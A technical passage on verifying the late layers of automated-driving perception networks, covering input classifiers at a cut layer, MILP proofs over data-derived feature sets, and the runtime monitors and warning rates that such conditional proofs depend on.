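The same rule applies to an ordinary test of the driving network. If the engineer ran the network on the 1,000 labelled bends and never saw the forbidden output, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 0.3%, without any proof. If h has a miss rate of 10%, the proof only shows that the network produces the forbidden output on at most about 10% of right-hand bends. So unless h is very accurate, the proof adds little to what the engineer knows about how often the network fails. However, it covers all the feature vectors that h recognises within the allowed region, including rare ones that would be missing from a sample of 1,000.

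That part of the proof also stays valid when the car drives on different roads, but γ does not. If the share of right-hand bends doubles to 40% and they look the same as before, the miss rate stays at 10% while γ rises to 4%. A change in how the bends look is worse because it can change the miss rate itself. Suppose 90% of the bends in the sample are on motorways, where h misses 5%, and 10% are on country roads, where it misses 55%. The average miss rate is still 10%, but it would be 55% for a car that drives only on country roads. It therefore makes sense to estimate the rate separately for each type of road, weather and light, and to repeat the estimate before extending the operational design domain. The images in Cheng and colleagues' experiment came from a single stretch of German motorway, so any estimate based on them would apply only to similar roads.

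### Errors that the classifier and the driving network share

The most serious weakness is that h and the driving output depend on the same early layers. For example, a right-hand bend might have worn markings and a bright repair seam that curves left. If the early layers respond to the seam, the feature vector will look like that of a left-hand bend. The late layers then steer far left, which the property forbids, but h outputs 0, so the proof does not cover the image.

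Better training of h cannot fix this. If a right-hand bend x₁ and a left-hand bend x₂ produce the same feature vector, then

h(f_l(x₁)) = h(f_l(x₂))

for every possible h, so h must be wrong about one of them. The missed tenth in the example above is therefore unlikely to be a random tenth. It probably contains many of the images on which the early layers failed, and these are also the images on which a wrong steering output is most likely.

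Xie and colleagues nearly raise this objection, although they do not discuss Cheng and colleagues' method. To avoid systematic errors, they advise that the network that recognises the condition be trained on different data from the network being verified, and preferably have a different architecture. An input classifier that reads the driving network's own features cannot fully meet these recommendations.

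In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) fed the features of an image classifier into CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. In one example, the classifier mistook a photograph of a plane for a ship. CLIP recognised the plane when it processed the photograph itself, but classified it as a ship when it received the classifier's features. Mangal and colleagues present this as evidence that the two models' features do not correspond perfectly. The same result would also be expected if the classifier's features had already lost the information that distinguishes the plane from a ship.

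One defence of the shared layers is that they make the proof feasible. Because h and the driving output start from the same feature vector, the verifier can ignore everything before the cut. If h generalised perfectly, the early layers could not lose a bend. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that h generalises perfectly, but it does not affect the logic of the proof. A runtime monitor can help when a lost bend produces an unusual feature vector, but not when the vector looks like that of an ordinary left-hand bend.

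The engineer can also cut the network at an earlier layer, where the features probably retain more of the image, but this leaves a larger part to verify. An easier precaution is to compare h with an independent source, such as the road's curvature on a map, over many recorded drives. People can then inspect the images where the map shows a right-hand bend and h outputs 0.

### The classifier that could not find traffic in adjacent lanes

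For some conditions, Cheng and colleagues could not train a usable classifier at all. When the condition was that other road users were in the adjacent lanes, h performed almost like a fair coin. They explain this with the information bottleneck theory, which Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied to deep networks in 2015. According to this theory, a network learns features T that retain as much information as possible about the desired output Y and as little as possible about the input X. In other words, training minimises

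I(X;T) − λ · I(T;Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and λ sets the balance between the two goals. If the next waypoint in the car's own lane does not depend on the cars beside it, the late layers have no reason to retain those cars.

The general theory is disputed. Its proponents described two phases of training, in which the network first fits the data and then compresses its features by discarding information about the input. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) recounts that Andrew Saxe and colleagues found compression in networks with the tanh activation function but not in ReLU networks, which still performed well on new data. This finding is relevant to the Audi network, whose late layers use ReLUs and batch normalisation. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019)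 reports no compression phase in standard convolutional networks, even with tanh. *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) cites other researchers who saw compression consistently only in the output layer.

Part of the dispute is about measurement. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) points out that common estimators of mutual information depend heavily on their settings for continuous, high-dimensional features. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) considers many earlier analyses unreliable for such reasons, and uses networks with binary neuron values to avoid the problem. It also finds that compression does not necessarily indicate better performance on new data. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that one estimator did not scale to convolutional networks as wide as VGG or ResNet. A camera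 network may well be that wide.

None of this shows that the Audi network's features contained information about the neighbouring cars. The critics dispute a general law of training, while Cheng and colleagues need only the weaker claim that this network discarded this information. But a failed classifier is weak evidence even for that claim, because the information might be present in a form that a small classifier cannot learn from the available images.

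Another line of research offers an explanation that does not depend on mutual information. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict speed and steering angle from 600,000 camera images from the CARLA driving simulator. By the end of training, the feature vectors just before the output lay almost entirely in a plane, although they had many more than two components. In general, the features collapsed to as many dimensions as the network had outputs. The collapse required weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, but a small amount was enough.

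Andriopoulos and colleagues' result suggests why an input classifier might fail, though they do not discuss such classifiers. After a complete collapse, the feature vector contains only the information in the output, so a classifier for neighbouring cars would have to infer them from the speed and steering angle.

For the same reason, even a classifier that works may be suspect. If h receives only the network's output in another form, it will detect a right-hand bend from the network's being about to steer right. The proof that h never outputs 1 while the network steers far left is then nearly circular. An engineer can test for this by training a second classifier on the final outputs alone. If it agrees with h on almost every image, the property gives little information about the road, and the cut should move to an earlier layer.

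For the adjacent lanes, Cheng and colleagues suggest looking for a counterexample by collecting more data or deliberately perturbing images. The failure may also indicate a problem with the network itself, because if its features contain no information about a car on the left, it cannot use that car's presence to avoid a waypoint on the left.

### Separate networks, captions and activation patterns

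Xie and colleagues avoid the shared layers by giving the condition a network of its own, which reads the pixels directly. In their notation, f is the network under verification and g the specification network that recognises, say, a stop sign:

if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate

They suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply such networks as a common reference. They call the approach the first of its kind, although Cheng and colleagues had used a trained network as a condition three years earlier.

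The drawback is that the verifier must analyse two whole networks from the pixels onwards, so Xie and colleagues used tiny ones. In one experiment, they reduced the driving task to classifying traffic signs in 16-by-16-pixel images, with 36 hidden neurons in f and 15 in g. They proved that whenever g recognised a sign of a given class, f assigned the same class, but thought the low resolution might explain this result. For the corresponding property on MNIST, the verifier found counterexamples in every case but one, where it ran out of time.

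Their method can also exclude noise by using an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. An autoencoder usually reproduces images poorly if they are unlike its training data, so the property covers only images that the autoencoder reproduces within a set tolerance. With this restriction, the MNIST counterexamples that Xie and colleagues show look much more like digits. But g and the autoencoder are also trained networks, and their errors limit the proof just as the errors of h do.

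Mangal and colleagues replace the labelled images with captions. CLIP turns pictures and text into vectors of 512 numbers, and a picture and a fitting caption get vectors that point in similar directions. They represent the concept "metallic" by averaging the vectors of several captions that mention a metallic object. They then fit a linear map, plus a constant, from the features of a ResNet18 image classifier to CLIP's picture vectors. This lets the verifier check, for example, that whenever the classifier outputs "truck", the concept "wheels" is stronger than "ears". Each check took at most a few seconds because only one linear layer followed the cut.

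The properties held only in small regions of the feature space, and each region with no violations contained a single image. The map also takes the ResNet's features as input, so the problem of shared errors remains, as with the plane that became a ship. For a driving network, an engineer would write captions such as "a road bending to the right", but would first have to check that CLIP reliably distinguishes right from left. Mangal and colleagues restrict their method to concepts that the vision-language model represents well.

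Geng and colleagues use a pattern of ReLU activations as the condition, which requires neither captions nor a second network. The pattern records which ReLUs are active and which are inactive for nearly all training images of a class. For the digit 1, a pattern built with a threshold of 99% fitted 959 of 1,135 test images, or 84%, and the verifier proved that the network classifies every input with this pattern as a 1. Patterns built the same way for the other digits fitted 71% to 82% of their test images. With a threshold of 100%, the pattern for 1 fitted 99% of the test images of that digit, but also eight images of other digits.

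An engineer could build such a pattern from images of right-hand bends, and its coverage would play the same role as the miss rate of h. If the early layers lose the information that an image shows a bend, the image would be unlikely to fit the pattern, so the proof would again not apply to it.

Other methods generate the images from a few physical quantities, such as fog density or the car's position. The condition is then a range of values for each quantity, and the open question is whether the generated images match those of a real camera.

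## Proving the property on the last layers

Once a trained classifier h replaces the condition φ, the engineer can leave out every layer before the cut and prove the property on the few that remain. The proof's usefulness then depends mainly on which feature vectors it covers. Trying to prove the property for every possible vector requires no assumption about the camera images, but usually fails. The engineer is much more likely to succeed by covering only vectors like those in the training data, though the proof then holds only while the car keeps producing such vectors.

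### From the cut to the verdict

The method of Cheng and colleagues comes down to six steps:

1. Choose the cut layer l. The layers after it form the late part of the network, G(z) = g_L( … g_{l+1}(z) … ), where z is a feature vector.
2. Train the input classifier h on the feature vectors at layer l, so that h and G read the same z.
3. Choose a region S of feature vectors and describe it with linear inequalities, for example a lower and an upper limit for each neuron.
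4. Write a MILP that contains the inequalities for S, the layers of G and h, the condition s(z) ≥ 0 on the classifier's score, and the inequalities of the forbidden output ψ.
5. Run the solver.
6. Read the answer. If the MILP has no solution, the property holds for every feature vector in S. If it has one, the solution includes a feature vector that h accepts and that leads to the forbidden output. If the solver runs out of time, the question stays open.

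The undecided ReLUs in h need binary variables, as those in G do, so it helps to keep the classifier small. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, use linear classifiers to recognise concepts such as "red" or "octagonal" in a hidden layer. In a MILP, a linear classifier adds one inequality and no binary variables, though it may fail to recognise conditions that a small network could learn.

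The solver can also search for the largest value an output can reach, which shows how close the network comes to the limit. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, did this for networks that suggest manoeuvres on a motorway. The 84 inputs describe the car's speed, the nearest vehicles and the road, so the condition "there is a vehicle on the left" needed no input classifier. For a network labelled 4×10, presumably four layers of ten neurons, the solver found the highest sideways velocity towards that vehicle in 5.4 seconds. For 4×50 it took 3.7 hours, and for 4×60 it ran out of time, although it proved in about three hours that the 4×60 network's velocity never exceeds 3 metres per second. The times do not grow smoothly with size, since 4×20 took 549 seconds and 4×25 only 28. Verifiers have become much faster since then, but an exact encoding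 is still easier to solve for a small part of the network near the output.

### Why leaving out the early layers is sound

Cheng and colleagues justify the cut with two lemmas. Both assume that h outputs 1 for every image that meets the condition, so the classifier's miss rate limits both the lemmas and the whole method.

Lemma 1: If no vector z of the same length as the feature vector satisfies both h(z) = 1 and ψ(G(z)), then the network has the property.

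The proof is by contradiction. If the network did not have the property, some image x would meet the condition φ and its output f(x) would satisfy ψ. Let z be the feature vector of x. The classifier would output 1 for z because x meets φ, and G(z) would equal f(x) because the late layers continue the computation from z. So z would satisfy both requirements, which contradicts the assumption that no such vector exists.

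Let S be a region that contains the feature vector of every possible image. If no z in S satisfies both h(z) = 1 and ψ(G(z)), the network has the property (Lemma 2).

The proof is the same, because the vector z in it comes from an image and therefore lies in S.

Lemma 1 is rarely useful in practice. It requires the late layers to behave safely on vectors with values in the millions, which the early layers never produce. The MILP encoding of a ReLU also needs finite bounds l and u, which may not exist if the feature vector is unbounded.

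Lemma 2 requires a sound enclosure, meaning a region guaranteed to contain every feature vector. Bound propagation can compute one by starting with every pixel between 0 and 1 and working through the early layers. This takes much less computation than an exact analysis of those layers, but the ranges may be far too wide at the cut. Even a perfect enclosure would contain the feature vectors of random noise, and the late layers would have to produce safe outputs for those too whenever h outputs 1.

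### A feature set taken from the training data

If the sound enclosure is too coarse, Cheng and colleagues replace it with the data-derived feature set. The engineer runs every training image through the network up to the cut and records each neuron's smallest and largest values. If a neuron's values lie between −0.1 and 0.6 on all training images, the proof considers only values in that range. Cheng and colleagues expect this to exclude unstructured images such as noise.

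The data-derived feature set does not satisfy the requirement of Lemma 2, because a new image can produce a vector outside it. A tunnel might do so if the training data contain none. The solver's answer therefore supports only a conditional statement:

if x meets φ and f_l(x) lies in the data-derived feature set, then f(x) does not satisfy ψ

This makes it an assume-guarantee proof, which holds only if the feature vector stays in the set. A runtime monitor has to check this assumption for each image during driving. The proof does not apply to an image whose feature vector is outside the set, though such an image is not necessarily dangerous.

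A larger set leads to fewer warnings on the road but makes the property harder to prove. Cheng and Yan widened the recorded ranges by a buffer so that a new image with values slightly outside the original ranges would not violate the assumption.

Separate ranges for each neuron form a box, which, like interval bounds, doesn't capture how neurons vary together. Cheng and colleagues found that boxes were often too coarse for a meaningful proof, so in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between adjacent neurons in the layer.

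For a cut at 256 neurons, the box has 512 inequalities and the adjacent differences add 510. Differences between all pairs would add 65,280, and the monitor would have to check each one for every image. Adjacent differences are convenient because common software computes them all with one instruction. However, the order of neurons in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so neighbours are no more likely to be related than any other pair. An engineer might get a tighter set from the same number of differences by choosing the pairs that vary together most closely in the data.

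A region defined by linear inequalities contains every blend of the feature vectors in it, just as one defined over images contains every blend of its images. Even the tightest such region therefore includes the midpoint between the feature vectors for a sharp left bend and a sharp right bend, though perhaps no image produces that midpoint. Several smaller regions can follow the data more closely, but the engineer then has to prove the property for each one, and the monitor has to check that the feature vector lies in at least one of them.

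### A worked example with two features

Suppose the cut layer has two neurons, n1 and n2, and both lie between 0 and 1 on all training images. The late part consists of a single weighted sum

y = n1 − n2

where positive y means steering left. The input classifier h says "right bend" when n1 + n2 ≥ 1. The property forbids y ≥ 0.5 on a right bend. There is no ReLU after the cut, so the MILP needs no binary variables and reduces to a linear program:

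0 ≤ n1 ≤ 1

0 ≤ n2 ≤ 1

n1 + n2 ≥ 1

n1 − n2 ≥ 0.5

The solver finds the solution n1 = 1, n2 = 0. The sum is 1, so h outputs "right bend", and y is 1, far above the limit. The proof therefore fails with the box alone.

Now suppose that n2 − n1 lay between −0.2 and 0.2 on every training image. The engineer adds this observation to the constraints:

−0.2 ≤ n2 − n1 ≤ 0.2

Since y is the negative of n2 − n1, it cannot exceed 0.2, a value it reaches on a right bend at (0.6, 0.4), for example. This is 0.3 short of the required y ≥ 0.5, so the program has no solution and the property is proved for the data-derived feature set. The new limits remove 64% of the square, including the point (1, 0).

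A stronger property would forbid y ≥ 0 on a right bend, so that the car could not steer straight ahead or left. This property still fails, because the point (0.5, 0.5), where the sum is 1, the difference is 0 and y is 0, satisfies all the constraints.

A weakness of the successful proof is that it never uses the classifier h. The difference limit alone keeps y at or below 0.2, whether or not h detects a right bend. The limit can only be this tight if the network never steered far left on any training image, and a realistic data set would include sharp left bends. Suppose an image of one has the features (0.7, 0.1). The sum is 0.8, so h correctly outputs 0, and y is 0.6, a correct hard left. But n2 − n1 is −0.6 on this image, so the lower limit drops from −0.2 to −0.6. The point (0.8, 0.2) now satisfies all the constraints, with a sum of 1 and y = 0.6, so the proof fails.

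One remedy is to build the region only from training images for which h outputs 1. The left bend then no longer affects the limits, and the proof succeeds again. The feature vector now only has to lie in the region when h outputs 1, so the monitor can ignore all other images. The engineer can check whether a proof depends on the condition by removing h from the MILP and solving it again.

### The Audi waypoint network

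Cheng and colleagues applied the method to a direct perception network that Audi developed. The network computes the next waypoint and the vehicle's orientation. It runs in parallel with the conventional system as a hot standby, ready to take over from it. The training data came from one segment of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and from different lanes. The layers near the output were ReLU or batch normalisation, so a MILP could represent them exactly.

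To solve the problem, Cheng and colleagues adapted *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018), a toolkit for safety engineering. Its verification function takes the lower and upper bounds, the network, the input constraints and the forbidden output, which closely matches the MILP above. In the published example, a network picks the car ahead for adaptive cruise control from up to ten detected vehicles, and the engineer checks whether it can pick vehicle 9 or 10 when only eight are present. Linear constraints can express this condition directly because the network's inputs are detections rather than pixels, whereas the Audi network needed the input classifier to supply the input condition.

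Cheng and colleagues proved some properties conditionally, including the standard example that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that the network never suggests steering straight ahead on a right bend. These results correspond to the two properties in the worked example, and the unproved one is more useful for keeping the car on the road.

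They suspect that the failure is mainly due to a limitation of the network itself. That is possible, but they show no image on which the network steers straight through a right bend. The feature set derived from the data might instead have been too coarse, or h might have accepted bends so slight that steering almost straight was correct. Without such an image, the failure doesn't support one explanation over another.

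The paper, first released in 2019 and published at the DATE conference in 2020, also omits most of the figures a reader would need to judge how well the method scales. It does not give the number of layers or neurons in the network, the cut layer, the length of the feature vector, the number of training images or the solving time. It also leaves out the number of properties attempted and proved, the accuracy of h, and the thresholds for "far left" and "bending right". The results show that the method can work on an industrial network, but without those thresholds a reader cannot tell exactly what was proved.

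The single stretch of motorway is a further limit, because the feature set derived from the data reflects only the conditions recorded there. The nn-dependability-kit toolkit can measure which conditions a data set covers. Three kinds of weather, day or night, inner or outer lane, three directions of curvature and a dry or wet surface give 72 combinations, of which six photographs from the A9 near Munich cover 8.3%. Adding more categories soon makes full coverage impossible, so the toolkit can instead count pairs, such as "night and wet". The six photographs cover 32 of the 57 pairs, and the toolkit then suggests what to photograph next. A measure like this shows which conditions are missing before anyone builds the feature set, but not how much the features vary within each combination.

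### Where to cut

Both lemmas hold at every layer, so the choice of cut depends on the amount of computation and the quality of the input classifier rather than on soundness. Cheng (2019) notes in *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving* that the main advantage of a late cut is that the time and precision of bound propagation do not depend on how many convolutional layers come before the cut. A camera network can therefore have more layers at the front without making the proof harder.

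In the TORCS network, for example, if all but the final layer end in ReLUs, a cut after the 256-neuron layer leaves no ReLUs in the late part, a cut one layer earlier leaves 256, and a cut two layers earlier leaves 4,352. Moving the cut one layer earlier also increases the feature vector from 256 to 4,096 numbers, so a data-derived region has many more directions in which it can include vectors that no image produces.

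The argument for an earlier cut is that the features there still describe the scene. Dankworth and Schwalbe point out that simple visual concepts may appear mainly in earlier layers and fade in later ones. Cheng and colleagues could train a classifier on the Audi network's late layers for the direction of the road, but not for traffic in adjacent lanes. The best cut may therefore depend on the property, but each additional cut needs its own feature set and monitor.

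A practical approach is to train h at the last hidden layer first. If h performs poorly on new images, or only repeats what the network's output already shows, the engineer moves the cut one layer back and tries again. The search ends when h is good enough or the solver no longer finishes. If the solver no longer finishes, the engineer has to retrain the network or change the property.

### Telling a spurious counterexample from a real one

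When the MILP has a solution, the engineer has a feature vector but no image. The counterexample is real if some image from the operational design domain meets the condition and produces this vector, or one close enough to give the same forbidden output. Otherwise, it is spurious. The lemmas don't help here because they apply only when the solver finds no solution.

The best first step is to run the network on all training images labelled "right bend" and look for the forbidden output, which requires no solver. In the worked example, the lower limit n2 − n1 = −0.2 comes from at least one recorded image, on which y is 0.2. If that image shows a right bend, it is a real counterexample to the property that forbids y ≥ 0. Otherwise, it does not settle whether the property holds.

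Next, the engineer compares the solver's vector with the recorded ones. The point (1, 0) has a difference of −1, while no training image has a difference below −0.2. This mismatch suggests that the region is too loose, and adding the missing limit removes the point. The solver may then return another vector, and the process repeats. Each limit taken from the data also strengthens the assumption behind the proof. With too many limits, the region contains little more than the training images, and the monitor will warn on nearly everything else.

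If the vector passes this comparison, the engineer can search for an image that produces it, for example by starting from a photograph of a right bend and gradually changing the pixels so that its feature vector approaches the solver's. Dankworth and Schwalbe propose a related search that does not start from a feature vector. It changes the image until the attached classifiers report the concepts and the network's output contradicts them, as when the classifiers report "red" and "octagonal" but the network does not report a stop sign. Any violation this search finds comes with an image, but a person still has to judge whether a camera could record that image and whether it shows what the classifiers report. Dankworth and Schwalbe describe the idea as work in progress.

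A failed search does not prove that the counterexample is spurious, because that requires showing that the early layers cannot produce the vector from any relevant image. Cheng and Yan describe a check of this kind for a network that has changed since its last proof, in which the verifier tests whether the first layers can reach the added part of an enlarged region. In a camera network, the engineer makes the cut to avoid analyzing those first layers. So in most cases the engineer can show that a counterexample is real but can only collect evidence that it is spurious.

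### Later proofs about late layers

Cheng and Yan tested late-layer verification on a one-tenth-scale vehicle that followed a race track. Its network took a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and output the horizontal position of the next waypoint in the image as a number between 0 and 1. They verified only the layers after the convolutions, largely, they explained, because of the limits of existing verifiers. They built the feature set from the neurons' recorded minimum and maximum values, without using differences between neurons. Their verifier was ReluVal, which is based on symbolic intervals. They report proof times only as ratios between runs, so this experiment doesn't provide the figures missing from the Audi study either.

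Mangal and colleagues worked with a larger network, but the part they verified was no larger. They proved that checking a property on an image classifier is equivalent to checking its last part on the feature vectors that the earlier layers produce. The equivalence holds only for the exact set of those vectors. Nobody knows how to describe that set for realistic images, so Mangal and colleagues used boxes around recorded features, as in the Audi study.

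Mangal and colleagues compared three kinds of box for the ResNet18 classifier. The first contained the features of all images that the network assigned to a class, and the second only those of the correctly classified images. For the third, they divided the images of a class by their pattern of neuron activations, which gave 11 smaller boxes for trucks and 10 for cars. They used the solver to measure how much each property could be violated within a box. Leaving out misclassified images reduced the violations, and the smaller boxes generally reduced them further, but only the single-image boxes had none. They found that the violations often came from noise in the region rather than from the network. They did not limit the differences between features, although such limits had helped with the Audi network.

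A newer approach builds the cut into the network from the start. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) combines a large controller, which processes images and instructions, with a small safety module of two layers with 32 neurons each. The controller passes the module a context vector of 12 to 128 numbers, depending on the task. The tanh function keeps each number between −1 and 1, so the box from −1 to 1 is a sound enclosure in the sense of Lemma 2. The proof therefore needs no feature set derived from data, and it covers every context vector the controller could output, including those it outputs when it completely misreads the scene.

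The conditions are also independent of the camera, because the properties refer to a few direct measurements that the safety module receives as well, such as 11 laser distances or the robot's position. A typical property forbids moving forward when an obstacle is close. Using direct measurements removes the input classifier and its errors, but works only if a separate sensor measures the condition. For a right-hand bend, a car could perhaps use the curvature from a map, but a network that relies on the camera alone has no such measurement.

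This guarantee is weaker than a MILP proof in one respect, because it is probabilistic and allows some violations. With a chosen probability, at most a small share of the volume that the verifier certifies as safe violates the properties. Outside the certified regions, a runtime shield replaces unsafe actions. With this shield, Corsi and colleagues observed no safety violations in three simulated environments, and they transferred one policy to a real indoor robot without retraining. They did not test a road vehicle.

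*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also recommends that, in systems containing very large models, formal proofs be reserved for the parts where they are feasible and contribute to the safety of the whole system. For direct perception, the Audi study remains the closest of these examples to a production car, and the later studies avoided its central difficulty. Cheng and Yan's experiment did not use a learned condition on the image, Mangal and colleagues analysed a classifier of everyday objects, and Corsi and colleagues took the safety conditions from other sensors.

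## Monitoring the assumption and reporting the proof as safety evidence

The conditional proof for the Audi network holds only while the feature vector stays in the data-derived feature set, so a runtime monitor has to check every image. The check takes little computation, but a set tight enough for a proof may cause more warnings than a car can act on.

### What the monitor has to check

The monitor reads the feature vector at the cut layer and tests it against every inequality that the proof used. In the two-feature example, these were

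0 ≤ n1 ≤ 1

0 ≤ n2 ≤ 1

−0.2 ≤ n2 − n1 ≤ 0.2

Suppose an image produces the vector (0.9, 0.4). Both values lie between 0 and 1, so a monitor that checks only the box gives no warning. The difference n2 − n1 is −0.5, so a monitor that also checks the difference does give one. The sum is 1.3, so the input classifier h reports a right bend, but y is 0.5, the forbidden hard left. The proof does not cover this vector, but an engineer who had installed only the box monitor would wrongly think it did.

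The region that the monitor accepts must lie inside the region that the proof covers. A small margin between the two regions guards against rounding errors. For example, the engineer can prove the property for differences between −0.21 and 0.21 and let the monitor accept only those between −0.2 and 0.2.

The car could also test the property directly by discarding any output of 0.5 or more whenever h classifies the road as bending right. This test needs no proof or feature set, and it would catch the vector (0.9, 0.4). Like the proof, it is only as reliable as h. The proof establishes, before the car drives, that the test will never discard an output while the vector stays in the set. Without the proof, the test might interrupt the steering on every tenth bend.

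Cheng and colleagues recommend a monitor even when there is no proof. Unusually high or low feature values can show that the training data have a gap or that the car has left its operational design domain.

### Boxes, differences and on/off patterns

Most monitors of this kind use boxes because a box for d neurons needs only 2d comparisons per image. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) considers more flexible shapes but chooses boxes, partly because they need little memory to store and little computation to build and check.

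In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) used several boxes for each class of an image classifier instead of one. They collected the feature vectors of the correctly classified training images, grouped the vectors of each class with a clustering algorithm, and put a box around each group. The monitor accepts an image only if its vector lies in one of the boxes for the class the network predicts. The check took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop. A direct perception network has no classes, but an engineer could divide the images by the heading the network outputs.

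Henzinger and colleagues also tried octagons, which are boxes with additional diagonal limits for every pair of neurons. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, boxes in four layers detected more digits of unknown classes than octagons in one layer, gave fewer false warnings, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. The Audi network still needs the difference limits, because boxes alone were often too coarse for a proof. An engineer could check the proof's inequalities at the cut layer and add boxes in other layers. The extra boxes only make the monitor stricter, so the proof would remain valid.

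A different design checks which neurons are active and ignores the size of their values. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded which ReLUs were active for each correctly classified training image. Their monitor accepts a new pattern if its Hamming distance from a stored one, the number of neurons in which the two differ, is within a set limit. With a limit of 1, the stored pattern 001 also admits 101, 011 and 000. The monitor stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph for sets of 0/1 lists, which in practice limits it to about 200 neurons.

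Such a monitor cannot check the assumption of the Audi proof. The vectors (0.9, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5) both have the pattern "on, on", so a monitor that has stored this pattern accepts both, although only (0.5, 0.5) lies in the feature set.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes/no answer with a score. One version counts how many of each box's limits the vector breaks and takes the lowest count. A car could use this count to choose between a mild and a strong response, but the proof's assumption is violated whenever the count is above zero.

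### Unfamiliar features and wrong outputs

A warning means only that the features are unlike those in the training data, and the output may still be correct. In the example, the vector (1.05, 0.95) lies outside the box and triggers a warning, although y is a permissible 0.1. Conversely, a sharp left bend might produce the vector (0.5, 0.5), which lies in the set. The monitor then gives no warning, even though y = 0 sends the car straight on. The proof doesn't rule out this error, because its property concerns only right bends.

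In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) argue that monitors for unfamiliar inputs should not read the network's features. If a feature looks abnormal, an engineer can't tell whether the image was unusual or the network misread an ordinary one. They tested several monitors on a network that locates the runway in images of a landing. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images by their strict standard. A box monitor on the network's last features rejected a fifth of these errors, or 4.0% of all images. It rejected another 6.6% of all images even though the network was right on them, so most of its warnings were false.

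The box monitor did even worse on images with heavy artificial noise. The network was wrong on 81.6% of these images, and the monitor caught only about 6% of those errors (4.7% of all the noisy images). A separate check of the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges rejected all of the noisy images, including those the network handled correctly. An obviously corrupted image can therefore still produce an ordinary-looking feature vector, which is a good reason to check the image itself as well.

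A network's confidence cannot reliably replace a monitor. *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez et al., 2020) describes a network that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. A few images produced activation patterns absent from the training data, yet the network classified them with at least 92% confidence.

### How many warnings to expect

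At 30 frames a second, a camera delivers 108,000 images an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per image means 108 false warnings an hour. These would probably come in bursts, because consecutive images are similar, but even a few bursts an hour would be too many if each one made the car brake. To get one false warning in ten hours, the rate would have to be about one in a million images.

The size of the training set gives a rough idea of what to expect. Suppose the limits come from N independent training images, and a new image comes from the same conditions. Each of the N + 1 images is equally likely to have the highest value of a given neuron, so the new image exceeds the recorded maximum with a probability of at most 1/(N + 1). The same is true of every other limit. With k limits, the probability of a warning is therefore at most

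k / (N + 1)

For a cut at 256 neurons and 100,000 training images, the 512 limits of the box give a warning rate of at most 0.51%, or about 550 warnings an hour. Adding limits on the differences between adjacent neurons doubles both figures. Using the differences between all pairs raises the bound to 66%. The actual rate should be lower, since one unusual image often breaks several limits. But the calculation assumes familiar conditions, and the rate could be much higher on a new kind of road.

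The limits that make a proof possible therefore also cause false warnings. A sensible compromise is to use the largest set for which the proof still succeeds. In the two-feature example, the engineer could widen the difference limits from ±0.2 to ±0.49, because y would stay below 0.5. The monitor would then warn less often but still reject (0.9, 0.4). In one MNIST experiment, Henzinger and colleagues found that enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all false warnings on the test images.

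Cheng and colleagues' MNIST results for activation patterns show what a looser monitor misses. Their network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. The last column follows from this rate and the other two columns.

| Allowed Hamming distance | Images with a warning | Share of warnings that were misclassifications | Share of misclassifications with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
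| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

Even the loosest of these monitors gave a false warning on about 0.4% of all images, which would be about 440 an hour at 30 frames a second. For stop signs, with an allowed distance of 3, more than half of the warnings were on images the network had misclassified. But the published percentages are consistent with 11 warnings on 240 images, so this result rests on very few cases.

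Results from 2025 and 2026 vary widely. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, trained a monitor to predict when a detector that reads laser scans would miss a road user, using statistics of the detector's activations over several consecutive scans. When set to catch 95% of the scans with a missed road user, the monitor gave false alarms on 75.9% of the scans without a miss, compared with 81.8% for a version that used one scan at a time. When set to catch half of the failures, the multi-scan monitor still gave false alarms on 23.9% of the scans without a miss.

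*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports far better figures. Its monitor detected 29 of 31 failures that the system itself had missed, and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 99% for the detection rate and up to 3.6% per scenario for the false-alarm rate.

None of these experiments used a direct perception network, and Cheng and colleagues give no error rates for a monitor on the Audi network. Anyone who wants to rely on that proof would first have to measure the monitor's warning rate on recorded drives.

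### What the vehicle can do after a warning

The monitor can finish before the controller uses the output, so the car can discard a suspect waypoint. If it flags only one image, the controller can keep following the previous waypoint, because at 72 km/h the car travels only 67 centimetres between images. If the warnings continue for a second, the car travels 20 metres, and on a bend it then needs another source of steering commands.

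One established solution is the Simplex architecture, which Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) describe in *Certified Control*. A complex controller and a simple, carefully verified one run in parallel. The engineer works out the states from which the simple controller can always bring the vehicle back to safety, and the system switches to that controller before the vehicle leaves those states. This works well when the controller is the weak point, but in an automated car the weak point is usually perception, and a backup controller that relies on the same camera network would fail with it.

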